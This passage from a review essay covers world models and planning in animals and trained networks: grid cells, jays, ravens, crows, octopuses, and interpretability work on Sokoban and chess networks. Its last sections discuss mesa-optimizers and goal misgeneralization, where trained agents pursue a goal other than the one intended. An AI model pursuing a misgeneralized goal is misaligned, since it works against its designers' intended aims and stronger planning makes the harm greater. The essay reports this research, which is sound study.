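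Later studies also found that agents don't always build maps. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) reports a compact world model in an agent trained on thousands of small mazes. But the agents in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), which learned to survive in a more open-ended simulation, did not use structured maps. An agent's behaviour may also affect whether it builds a map. *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026) compares agents that had the same network and learning objective but explored to different degrees. Exploration produced internal representations arranged like the space around the agent, and chasing rewards disrupted them. An agent that repeats a few rewarding routes has little experience of how other places connect. The same difference between exploring and chasing rewards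 appeared when the researchers trained the model on the paths of real mice.

### Accurate maps and unreliable routes

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind large language models, on records of turns taken by taxis in Manhattan. The networks learned to give valid directions between two intersections and usually found the shortest route. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map that the networks' answers implied, it looked little like Manhattan. The networks also coped badly with detours. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks' world models were incoherent.

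*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) found a highly accurate map of Manhattan inside one of these networks, a version trained on random walks through the streets. The faults lay in how the network found its position on the map and used it to choose turns. The map reconstructed from the network's answers was therefore a misleading guide to the map inside it.

This complicates the theorems on capable agents, which guarantee that a world model can be recovered from an agent's choices only if the agent performs well enough. An agent's mistakes may come from a poor map or from poor use of a good one. Likewise, a displaced bee that flies the wrong way may have no map, or it may have misjudged where it is on its map. The taxi network had a map but no reliable procedure for using it, which is also a reason not to infer planning from a map alone. Networks trained on games allow more direct tests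 of planning.

### Grid cells in trained networks

In 2018, two teams reported that networks trained on path integration had developed grid cells, or something like them. Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, gave their networks a simulated animal's velocity and trained them to output its position. Some units became active at places that formed a repeating pattern across the floor, and others became active near its borders. Cueva and Wei suggested that the brain's grid and border cells might be "a natural solution" for representing space efficiently. Andrea Banino and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind wrote that grid-like representations had emerged "in a generic network trained to path integrate". If these reports were right, natural selection and gradient descent had converged on a distinctive structure at the level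 of single cells.

The resemblance was weaker than it first looked. Cueva and Wei's patterns were mostly square, whereas the brain's are triangular. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) compared Banino and colleagues' units with smoothed random noise, which forms blobs that sometimes look like a grid by chance. The units scored no higher than the noise for resemblance to a grid.

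Sorscher and colleagues trained three kinds of network to report position as the activity of simulated place cells, and obtained regular triangular grids in all three. The patterns depended on the form of the place cells. When each cell responded in a broad area around its location, the networks learned square patterns. When a ring of inhibition surrounded that area, the patterns became irregular. They became triangular when Sorscher's team also kept the activity of the network's units from going below zero, which real firing rates can't do. According to the researchers' theory, a centre with an inhibitory ring around it favours waves of one width, and three such waves crossing at 60 degrees add up to a triangular grid.

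In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete asked how often path integration produces grid cells when researchers don't set out to obtain them. They trained more than 11,000 networks with different designs and training settings. Most learned to track their position to within 10 centimetres in an arena 2.2 metres wide. Few developed grid-like units, even though the researchers counted a network as a possible success if a single unit passed the threshold. They concentrated on settings similar to those that had produced grids before, so grids would probably have been rarer in a broader search.

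The grid patterns appeared only when networks output their position through simulated place cells with a particular kind of inhibitory ring. They didn't appear when networks output coordinates instead. Real place cells vary in size, and many respond at several locations. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the simulated cells this variety, the networks tracked position just as well but had no grid cells. A width chosen by the programmer determined the grid spacing, and each network developed only one grid module, whereas a rat has several.

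According to *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023), Sorscher and colleagues published a reply in which they treated the criticism as an accusation of undisclosed fine-tuning and argued that the unified theory already accounted for the new results. They also claimed that grids survive changes in the width of the simulated place cells, and that cells without the ring can produce lattices under the right settings. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that the reply covered only widths from 11 to 13 centimetres, and that grids often disappeared when they tested widths from 8 to 20 themselves. The lattices without the ring came from a different type of network and depended on randomly switching off half of certain units during training. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched off a smaller share, the lattices vanished but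 path integration remained good.

The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Sorscher and colleagues themselves describe the inhibitory ring as essential, and their theory explains what it does. But the ring doesn't improve path integration, and biologists haven't observed it in real place cells. Networks can develop grids in response to it even when they receive no information about movement. So these grids are poor evidence that selecting for path integration alone produces grid cells. The researchers also knew what grid cells looked like before they started, and searching through designs until that pattern appears will produce convergence whether or not the task does. In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) conclude that grid cells in brains probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

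Path integration does seem to be part of the explanation, though. Dorrell and Whittington point out that networks trained only to encode position can form triangular patterns, but in two orientations 30 degrees apart. Adding path integration aligns the patterns, as in a real module. With plenty of neurons, the best code is place cells. Grid cells become the best solution when neurons are scarce, firing can't be negative and the animal has to update its position from its own movement. Several modules are optimal only if the code is also judged by whether it separates positions that are easy to confuse, with no extra credit for separating those that are already distinct. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models that produce several modules on this basis without building them in.

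This describes the conditions for convergence fairly precisely, and they are much stricter than just being trained to path integrate. Brains may well meet them, because neurons use energy and can't fire at negative rates. An artificial network meets them only if its designers impose similar limits.

Even networks that develop convincing grid cells may not work as brains do. In the leading models of the brain, grid cells track movement. In some of these networks, units that respond in parallel bands across the floor do this instead, and the network can path-integrate without its grid cells. Training seems to produce place-like units more reliably than grid-like ones. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026), ten networks that differed only in their random starting point developed an average of 299 place-like units (standard deviation 5) and 30 grid-like units (standard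 deviation 19). Changing one component of the model cut the number of grid-like units from 58 to 3.

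## Separately evolved intelligence in crows, apes and octopuses

An animal or network can have a good map without using it to plan. The best evidence for planning in nonhuman animals comes from great apes and corvids, the family that includes crows, ravens and jays. Their last common ancestor lived about 320 million years ago and probably couldn't plan. If both groups now use a world model and a goal representation to choose actions, natural selection has produced agent-like structure at least twice. Octopuses, which are much more distantly related to both groups, may be another case.

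### Food caching in jays

Jays hide food and come back for it hours or months later. *Episodic memory in animals?* (Zentall, 2025) describes a classic experiment in which scrub-jays hid peanuts and wax worms. The jays prefer the worms, but the worms rot. They searched for the worms more after 4 hours than after 124 hours, so they remembered when they had hidden the food as well as where.

In a later, more demanding experiment, jays hid crickets and peanuts in a different tray on each of three days. When they got the first two trays back, they discovered that crickets now rotted within three days, which they hadn't known when they hid the food. They then searched the third tray more for peanuts than for crickets. To do this, a jay has to combine its memory of what it hid with something it learned afterwards. This combined knowledge is a small world model, because it predicts what the jay will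 find if it looks in a particular place.

In 2007, Caroline Raby and colleagues tested whether scrub-jays also prepare for a future need. On six mornings, each jay was placed in one of two compartments. It always got breakfast in one and went hungry for two hours in the other. The jays had one chance to store food in both compartments, on the sixth evening, and they stored more where they had gone hungry. When each compartment offered a different food for breakfast, the jays tended to store in each the food it lacked.

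The psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested a simpler explanation. Jays may just tend to store a food wherever they haven't usually found it, which would spread their supplies and protect them from thieves. Amodio, Brea and colleagues tested this rule against planning in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (2021). Their jays visited compartments A, B and C in rotation and found food every second day. A jay that found food on the first day had, by the ninth, found it twice each in A and C but only once in B. Its next visit would be to A, on a day without food. A jay that planned ahead should therefore store food in A, while one following Shettleworth's rule should store it in B.

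The six jays that completed this version neither planned nor followed Shettleworth's rule. Amodio and colleagues put the probability of an even spread across the compartments at 0.72, compared with 0.16 for Shettleworth's rule and 0.002 for planning. The schedule may have been too complicated for the birds. Another team failed to repeat the breakfast result in Canada jays, though it also tested only six.

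*Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* (Brea, Clayton and Gerstner, 2023) describes simulated jays that can't plan. They get hungry, remember hidden food, and learn from experience how readily to store food in each place. A jay becomes more likely to store food in a place where it has been hungry, which is enough to explain the breakfast experiment. The model reproduced the main findings of 28 experiments at least as well as a model that replayed past events before each choice. Jays may still plan, but these experiments can't distinguish planning from a learned rule of thumb.

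### Tool planning in apes and ravens

Jays specialise in hiding food, so selection may have given them particular rules for it. Testing tool use in animals that don't normally use tools avoids this problem. In 2006, Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call taught bonobos and orangutans to get food from an apparatus with a tool. They then blocked the apparatus, offered suitable and unsuitable tools, and sent each ape to a waiting room. The apes chose suitable tools and brought them back more often than expected by chance, in some tests after 14 hours.

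As a control, two other apes received food for bringing back the tool without having to use it. They brought it back on only 2 of 16 trials. Mulcahy and Call argued that if apes carried the tool merely because they associated it with food, they should have carried it in the control too.

In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) adapted such tests for five ravens. Ravens don't habitually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild. The ravens learned to open a box with a stone and to exchange a token for food. Later, in a different place, they chose from a tray that held three useless objects and either the stone or the token. In two of the experiments, the tray also held a small piece of food.

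| Delay before the item was useful | Food on the tray | Chose the stone | Chose the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | No | 89% | 99% |
| 17 hours | No | 94% | 100% |
| 15 minutes | Yes | 74% | 73% |
| None | Yes | 100% | 100% |

All the ravens chose the useful item on their first trial, before they could have learned from the test. They also resisted the food more often when the better reward would come sooner, which Kabadayi and Osvath took as evidence that the birds considered the delay. They argued that the delay shouldn't matter if the stone were valuable in itself.

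*What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) showed that the token could matter to an animal that doesn't look ahead. In its model, each experience moves an object's value a fifth of the way towards the value of whatever follows it. The ravens had exchanged the token for food at least 35 times before the test, enough to make the token almost as valuable as the food in the model. The large reward is worth 6 and the small one 2, so the simulated raven chooses the token over the small reward on the first trial. It also does better without a delay, because each choice then leads straight to a reward.

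The model matched the main patterns in both studies, though it underestimated the ravens' success with the stone and fitted the ape control worst. Lind suggests the link between tool and food was less clear to the apes in that control. An even simpler model, in which only the action just before a reward gains value, failed completely.

In *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly*, Osvath and Kabadayi (2018) answered earlier critics by defining flexible planning as making decisions about futures the animal can't currently sense, in domains for which it has no predisposition. Lind's simulated ravens meet that definition, yet they can't compare imagined outcomes. The definition is therefore too weak to show agent-like structure, which depends on how the animal chooses. Osvath had recognized the problem earlier, when he co-wrote *Great apes can defer exchange* (2013), which allows that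 apes might pick a token because training had made it so rewarding.

### Crows choosing between useful tools

A better test offers several tools that have all been useful before. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) describes such a test, run by a team that included both supporters and critics of the idea that animals plan. The crows learned to use a stick with a tube, a stone with a platform and a hook with a food dispenser. They then learned a routine in which they saw the baited tube, moved next door, chose an object from a tray five minutes later, and returned to the tube after another ten minutes.

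In the test, the crow saw either the platform or the dispenser. The tray held all three tools, a ball and a piece of apple. A crow that relied on past rewards should have taken the stick, which had earned the most food in training. Five of the nine crows had dropped out during training. Of the remaining four, three chose the right tool on 9, 7 and 7 of their 10 trials, and the fourth chose it on 3. Random choice would average 2.

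These results are much harder to explain by the value of the tools alone. The crows had to remember which apparatus was next door and know which tool worked on it. But they may not have imagined using the tool. Remembering the platform could have brought the stone to mind by association. Boeckle and colleagues suggest a further test in which the crow watches someone remove or destroy the apparatus, after which a planner should take the apple. Like outcome devaluation in rats, this would show whether the choice depends on the outcome.

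*New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems* (2019) describes a related experiment in which crows had to use one tool to get another, which they needed to reach food, without seeing all the stages at once. One bird, Saturn, was right on all 20 trials, and another, Triton, on 16. A crow called Saturn, presumably the same one, was the bird that failed the test by Boeckle and colleagues, so passing one planning test apparently doesn't guarantee passing another.

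### The bird pallium and the mammalian cortex

The pallium is the upper part of the forebrain. In mammals, most of it is a layered sheet, the cortex, while in birds it consists largely of clusters of neurons. Bird neurons are small and tightly packed. In 2016, Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted about 1.2 billion neurons in a raven's pallium, roughly as many as in the cortex of a capuchin monkey, whose brain weighs nearly four times as much as a raven's.

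The two structures can also work in similar ways. When crows reported whether they had seen a faint signal, neurons in part of the pallium responded in two stages, much like neurons in the primate cortex. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (Veit, Browning and colleagues, 2025) notes that crows and primates could have inherited this similarity from a common ancestor or evolved it independently.

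Three papers in *Science* in February 2025 examined how far the underlying circuits are inherited. One of them, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña and colleagues, 2025), compared chicks, geckos and mice, which are all amniotes, the group that contains mammals, birds and reptiles. Their sensory circuits have similar layouts, but the neurons at matching points in the circuits form at different times and in different regions of the embryo. Inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, develop in much the same way across the species, but most excitatory neurons, which activate others, develop differently. The team concluded that the circuits evolved separately. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), a team member compared them to the wings of birds and bats.

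Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues, in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (2025), sorted cells from chickens, mice and reptiles by which genes were active. They also found that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron with other amniotes. Excitatory types were similar in the hippocampus but had diverged elsewhere. The conserved hippocampus is another reason not to count the spatial maps of birds and mammals as having evolved independently.

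In *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, Nikolai Hecker and colleagues compared the stretches of DNA that control which genes are active in each cell type. The matches were again close among inhibitory neurons and mixed among excitatory ones. Neurons in one region of the bird pallium most resembled those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

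So birds and mammals seem to have evolved similar circuits partly from cell types inherited from a common ancestor, which is a form of deep homology. As with eyes, the shared parts don't imply that the ancestor had the complete structure. But none of these papers covers the circuits that crows or apes use for planning. Even if the sensory circuits had a single origin, planning could have evolved later in each lineage, since most birds and mammals show little sign of it.

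### What octopuses add

The last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates lived more than 550 million years ago and was probably a small worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, roughly two-thirds of them in its arms. Octopuses evolved both this large nervous system, which has no pallium, and their camera eyes separately from vertebrates.

In 2016, Jonas Richter, Binyamin Hochner and Michael Kuba gave seven octopuses an L-shaped container of food that they had to pull through a tight hole in a barrier. The container fit only at the right angle. The researchers then changed its starting position, made the barrier opaque, and finally varied the position at random. The octopuses slowed down at each change but recovered quickly, and all seven completed every stage. This is flexible behaviour, but the animals could feel the container throughout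 and may have adjusted their movements by trial and error.

Evidence of preparing for the future is sparser. Veined octopuses in Indonesia carry halves of coconut shells across open seabed and later hide inside them. The shells are awkward to carry and offer little protection on the way, so the benefit comes later. But an inherited tendency to carry shells could produce the same behaviour. Cuttlefish, relatives of octopuses, ate fewer crabs by day when they could rely on getting shrimp, which they prefer, at night, and ate more crabs again when the shrimp became unpredictable. Learning from reward could explain this, as it could for the ravens. Nobody has published an octopus equivalent of the crows' tool test.

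An octopus also divides control between brain and body. A detached arm can still extend almost normally when researchers stimulate its nerve cord. But an intact octopus can learn to guide one arm through a transparent maze to food that it can only see, so the brain can direct an arm towards a target. The brain may specify roughly where the arm should go and leave the details to the arm. If so, an octopus might represent its goal in its brain and hold part of its world model in its arms.

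### How many lineages plan?

Kulveit and Hadshar list primates, corvids, elephants and cetaceans (whales and dolphins) as groups in which some form of higher intelligence evolved. There is a good case for adding parrots and cephalopods. Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* can look over two routes from a perch and take the one that leads to prey, even when they lose sight of the prey on the way. But only apes and corvids have passed tests of planning tool use over long delays, and researchers still dispute how to interpret those tests. A fair count is two probable origins of flexible planning and a few possible ones.

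Failures on planning tests are also evidence. Kabadayi and Osvath note that monkeys don't solve the tool and bartering tasks, although many monkeys live in complicated societies and remember where to find fruit. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (2024) reports that squirrel monkeys succeeded in a different test of preparing for a future need, while rats and rhesus macaques appeared to fail. Animals can fail because a test is unsuitable, so these failures are only weak evidence that a species can't plan.

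Most life has no brain, and the most successful organisms, measured by the carbon they contain, don't plan. In 2018, Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, with 450 billion in plants, 70 billion in bacteria and 2 billion in animals. Wild birds and mammals together hold less than 1% of the animal carbon.

Selection for intelligence can evidently weaken or reverse, since some lineages have lost their brains or evolved smaller ones. Clams belong to the same phylum as octopuses, but their ancestors lost their heads, and clams now have only a few clusters of neurons. Myxozoans, tiny parasites related to jellyfish, have no neurons. *Myotragus*, an extinct relative of goats that lived on Majorca without large predators, had a brain about half the size expected for its body.

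### Costs and conditions

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy at rest. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues studied the trade-offs of a larger brain by breeding guppies for brain size. After two generations, brains in the large-brained lines were about 9% larger than in the small-brained lines. Large-brained females did better in a learning test, but large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer young. In a later experiment with predators, large-brained females survived better. Whether a larger brain benefits a guppy overall therefore depends on its environment.

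Variable environments are one proposed condition for intelligence, because an animal that can work out a new response doesn't have to wait for its species to evolve one. Daniel Sol and colleagues studied more than 600 cases in which people introduced birds to new places, and found that species with larger brains for their size were more likely to establish themselves. This fits the theorems on capable agents, which show that agents need more predictive information to handle a broader range of tasks.

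Social competition is another possible reason intelligence evolved. Kulveit and Hadshar point out that an animal soon gains little from modelling a fixed environment in more detail. But if the important part of its environment is other clever animals, each improvement in its modelling makes further improvement useful to its rivals. The evidence is mixed. In a 2017 comparison of more than 140 primate species, Alex DeCasien and colleagues found that diet predicted brain size better than social life did.

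A long life gives an animal more time to benefit from what it learns, and apes, ravens and elephants all live for decades. Octopuses don't fit this explanation or the one based on social competition, because most live largely alone and die within a year or two. Piero Amodio and colleagues suggested in 2019 that cephalopods became intelligent after losing their protective shells, which exposed them to many kinds of predator. If octopuses do turn out to plan, neither a long life nor a complicated society can be necessary for planning, and facing a wide range of problems might be enough.

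### Observer selection

Humans are the clearest example of a species that plans, but our existence is weak evidence of how easily planning evolves. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom explain why in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Even if intelligent life evolves on only one suitable planet in a billion, everyone who wonders about the odds will live on a planet where it evolved. The same would be true if it evolved on every second planet, so we can't tell which is right from the fact that it evolved here.

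This conclusion depends on how one should reason about one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, one should reason as if one were randomly chosen from all the observers who actually exist, which supports the argument above. The rival self-indication assumption gives more weight to hypotheses on which more observers exist. If it is correct, our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Philosophers haven't settled which assumption to use.

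Separate origins in other lineages avoid much of this problem, because humans could have existed without clever crows. Suppose 20 lineages descend from the first amniotes, and each has the same chance of evolving flexible planning. Ours must have succeeded for us to be here asking the question. If the chance is 10%, the probability that at least one of the other 19 also succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁹, or about 86%. If the chance is one in a million, the probability is about 0.002%. Finding that crows plan would therefore favour the 10% hypothesis over the one-in-a-million hypothesis by a factor of more than 40,000.

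But crows and humans share all their evolutionary history up to about 320 million years ago, when their lineages split. If the first amniotes had an extremely unlikely feature that made planning easy to evolve, we would find it in our own ancestry however rare it was, and crows would have inherited it too. So crows are evidence only about the steps since the split. Better evidence of planning in octopuses would be especially valuable because it could cover more than 200 million years of earlier steps. Neither animal can show how likely neurons or complex cells were to evolve, since all three lineages inherited them. Nor can they show how hard it is to get from a crow's abilities to a human's, because as far as we know only one lineage has done it.

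## World models and planning in networks trained on games

Researchers can record every internal value in a trained network, change any of them and run the same situation again, whereas they can only infer a crow's planning from its behaviour. Some of the most detailed results come from networks that play board games or solve puzzles, because the rules are simple enough for researchers to work out beforehand what a plan would look like.

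### Probes and interventions

A network's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes an input. A probe is a small, separate model that researchers train to read some variable from the activations, such as whether a certain square has a black disc on it. The network that drew floor plans from the memories of blind navigation agents was a probe.

An accurate probe can mislead, because it may compute the answer from the activations when the network itself hasn't. Researchers guard against this by using simple probes and checking that they perform much worse on the raw input than on the activations. A network may also contain information that it never uses. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that, at the start of a line, most of the language models it tested contain information about how the line will continue but don't use it.

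An intervention tests whether a network uses the information that a probe finds in its activations. Researchers change the activations so that the probe gives a different reading, then check whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

### Othello

Kenneth Li and colleagues applied both methods to the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it encloses in a line. Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal next moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They found the state of the board represented in the network's activations, and altering that representation changed the moves it predicted. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello and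 concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

A network can represent the board accurately without having learned the general rules of the game. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, a 2024 LessWrong post, argued that the original network works out the board from many local rules, each covering a particular pattern on a few squares. This would still be a world model, because it predicts how each move changes the board, but more like a collection of rules of thumb than a compact theory of the game.

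*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) points out that the moves in the Othello network's training data were chosen at random from the legal ones. Training therefore did not favor winning over losing. This shows that a network can develop a world model just by learning to predict, without a goal or any planning.

### The learned optimization argument

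*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Evan Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) argued that some kinds of training favour systems that themselves search for good actions, which it called mesa-optimizers. Wentworth restates this informal argument in terms of how many times one must halve the set of possible strategies to find a good one. Picking the best of 1,024 strategies, for example, takes ten halvings. Training can do some of the halvings, and the trained system can do the rest at run time, when it faces a particular situation. Leaving more of them until run time helps when the best action varies a lot and the system can observe how, as with the squirrel that has to find out where this year's nuts are.

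This doesn't quite show that the system will search, because a system that follows a rule of thumb can also respond to observations, as a thermostat does. Search has the advantage only when situations vary too much for a manageable set of rules to cover.

The puzzle game Sokoban meets this condition well. The player walks through a small walled grid and must push four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. On an 8×8 grid there are about 310 billion ways to place the boxes and targets on separate squares, even before counting different wall layouts. The whole level is visible from the start, but nearly every level needs a different solution.

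### Extra thinking time in Sokoban

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks on 900,000 Sokoban levels, using only reward for solving them. Their best design, DRC, has a memory laid out as a grid that matches the board and runs several rounds of computation before each move. Nothing in the design simulates future moves. After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of levels that were not in its training set.

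Guez and colleagues made trained networks wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level before moving. This raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. A lookup table would gain nothing from extra time, so the networks were probably using it for further computation.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a DRC network. For each square, they trained probes to predict which way the network would next push a box off it, if at all, and from which direction the player would next step onto it. The probes did far better on the network's activations than on the raw board. When drawn as arrows, the probes' predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and became more accurate when the network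 had extra time. In some levels, a route ran into an obstacle and then changed to go around it.

To test whether the network follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They changed the network's activations to remove the short route from the plan and add the first step of the long one. The player then took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they changed. When the choice was between two routes for a box, the changes worked in 56% to 81% of cases. Random changes of similar size worked in at most 34% of cases.

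Bush and colleagues count a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. There is good evidence that this network forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it consists mostly of examples in which the network abandoned a bad route.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports similar plans on harder levels, where a probe predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Early in a level, the network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step carries a small penalty. Its plan improves faster during these circles than at other times, and forcing it to wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. The network seems to have learned to give up a little reward for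 more time to plan.

When Taufeeque and colleagues pushed the network into a poor plan, it usually formed a better one as soon as they stopped intervening. In this case, researchers can watch the process that produces the agent-like behaviour.

### How the Sokoban network plans

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism. The network's memory consists of many channels, each covering the whole board. In some channels, high activity on a square means that a box on that square will move in a particular direction, such as right. The network builds a route in these channels as follows:

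1. Activity starts next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Learned connections extend it one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They favour straight lines, but can also turn corners.
3. Walls produce negative activity. This spreads back along a blocked route and erases its last few steps, so that another route can grow.
4. If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

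When the researchers erased what the plan channels had stored from earlier steps, the success rate fell by 58%. Doing the same to the other channels reduced it by only 11%. The network had more plan channels than other channels, but when the researchers erased equal numbers of each, erasing the plan channels still reduced the success rate by 41%. They found the same mechanism in four more networks that differed only in their random starting point.

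The process partly resembles how a slime mould chooses between foods, since each part responds mainly to its neighbours. But the network does this on an internal representation of the board before it moves any boxes.

The network contains part of a world model, because the connections that extend a route encode where each push will take a box. But the same connections also build the plan, so training produced planning without the separate parts that Wentworth's strict standard requires.

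It is less clear whether the process counts as search. In 2024, Taufeeque's team tentatively concluded that the network doesn't generate several plans, predict how good each would be and pick the best. They couldn't find a value for each plan in its activations. The mechanism they described in 2025 does compare partial routes, but only by selecting the one with the stronger activity. That is enough to solve most levels, and training that selects for solving them may require nothing more.

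### Which networks plan, and how far plans transfer

The table compares several designs that Guez and colleagues trained on Sokoban. The evidence on plans inside the ResNet comes from similar networks that Bush's and Taufeeque's teams trained.

| Design | Unseen levels solved | Evidence of planning |
|---|---|---|
| DRC, with a grid-shaped memory | 99% | Contains plans, acts on them and benefits from extra time |
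| ResNet, a deep network without memory | 96% | Contains plans that improve from layer to layer, but can't use extra time |
| I2A, with built-in simulation of future moves | 84% | Built in by its designers |
| LSTM, with a memory not arranged as a grid | 74% | A smaller version showed no benefit from extra time |
| ATreeC, with a built-in search tree | 57% | Built in by its designers |

Planning appeared in DRC networks of several sizes and in networks without memory, so it doesn't depend on one exact design. But all these networks process the board as a grid, which suits a game where each move affects only neighbouring squares. Bush and colleagues also found weaker evidence of planning in a DRC network that played a simplified Pac-Man. They say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. The Sokoban results therefore support the learned optimization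 argument, but only where the network's design makes planning easy to learn.

Variety in training mattered too, as the argument predicts. When Guez and colleagues trained a small DRC network on only 10,000 levels, it did 33.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on those it had seen. The gap for a larger network was only 6.5 points, so a system may also need enough capacity to learn a general method. The researchers didn't look inside these networks to check whether the ones that generalized badly lacked plans.

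A network that plans should handle unfamiliar levels better than one that has memorized solutions, and the DRC networks do handle them to some extent. They trained on levels with four boxes, but the larger network's success rate fell by only 3.5 points on levels with seven. Taufeeque's team also replaced the network's output stage so that it could handle boards of any size. The modified network solved 221 of 486 levels that were no larger than its training levels, but only 64 of 484 that were both wider and taller. Some of this difference is probably because larger levels are harder in general.

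One reason for the failures is that the activity representing the network's plan fades with distance. As a result, the network solved every simple zigzag corridor up to 15×15 squares but none larger. When the researchers strengthened the connections that maintain the plan, it could solve corridors up to 25×25. The planning method transferred to larger levels, but training had made it only strong enough for small ones.

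### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs, normally combines a neural network with a separate program that searches through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program to see whether it looks ahead on its own. They used 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version didn't, and focused on the square the player would move a piece to after the opponent's reply.

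For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position, such as adding a piece, that changed the best move. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered position into the original. Doing this for the square of the future move reduced the network's preference for the right move, equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. For the most important of the unrelated squares, the average effect was equivalent to a drop to about 37%. A simple probe could also read the future move from the activations with 92% accuracy. So the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one, at least in difficult puzzles like these.

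Leela is weaker evidence than the Sokoban networks that planning arises without a planner to imitate, because its training data came from a search program. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains that Leela's network learns to predict which moves that program will examine most. Nobody built look-ahead into the network, but training rewarded it for imitating a system that looks ahead.

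Sandmann and colleagues also found that Leela's network often computes the right move and then plays a different one. They read off the move each layer would choose, and identified 8,648 puzzles that an intermediate layer solved but the final output got wrong. Look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of them, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When the researchers weakened its tendency to play safe moves, it solved 71.7% of them.

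The network therefore contains both look-ahead and rules of thumb, and sometimes the rules of thumb determine what it does. Similarly, a rat can keep pressing a lever out of habit for food it no longer eats. Finding a planner inside a system doesn't guarantee that the planner controls the system's behavior.

### Do these networks represent goals?

There is direct evidence of world models and planning in these networks, but much less evidence about goals. Some of the Sokoban network's channels mark the targets' locations, so its record of where the boxes should go can change from level to level. But the aim in every level it trained on was to put boxes on targets. That aim may be built into connections throughout the network, with no separate part that could be changed to give the network a different aim.

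Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) claim that the network is a mesa-optimizer and that what it values differs slightly from what training rewarded. Training penalized every step, so the network should prefer short routes. It usually takes them, but only because they are quicker to complete in its memory. When the researchers gave it a route of 13 squares and one of 7, each complete except for the last two squares, it chose the longer one. This shows that the preference for short routes is a side effect of how the network plans, but not that the network has a goal representation that could change independently.

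In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lauro Langosco and colleagues studied agents' goals by changing the environment after training. They trained agents on an obstacle course with a coin always at the far end, then moved the coin. The agents still got past the obstacles but often ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than the intended goal. Agents did better when some of their training levels had the coin in other places.

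Training on average performance may not correct this problem. Suppose the coin is somewhere else in one level out of 100. An agent that always runs to the end loses at most 1% of its reward on average, so training penalizes this behavior only slightly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead considers training that minimizes the largest regret in any level, which makes rare levels count as much as common ones. It proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximizes average reward but not when it approximately minimizes the largest regret. In experiments on small grid worlds, existing regret-based methods reduced the problem, though they didn't always find the policy that the theory requires.

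Better planning can make a wrong goal more harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if an agent plans towards the wrong outcome, improving its world model may only help it reach that outcome.

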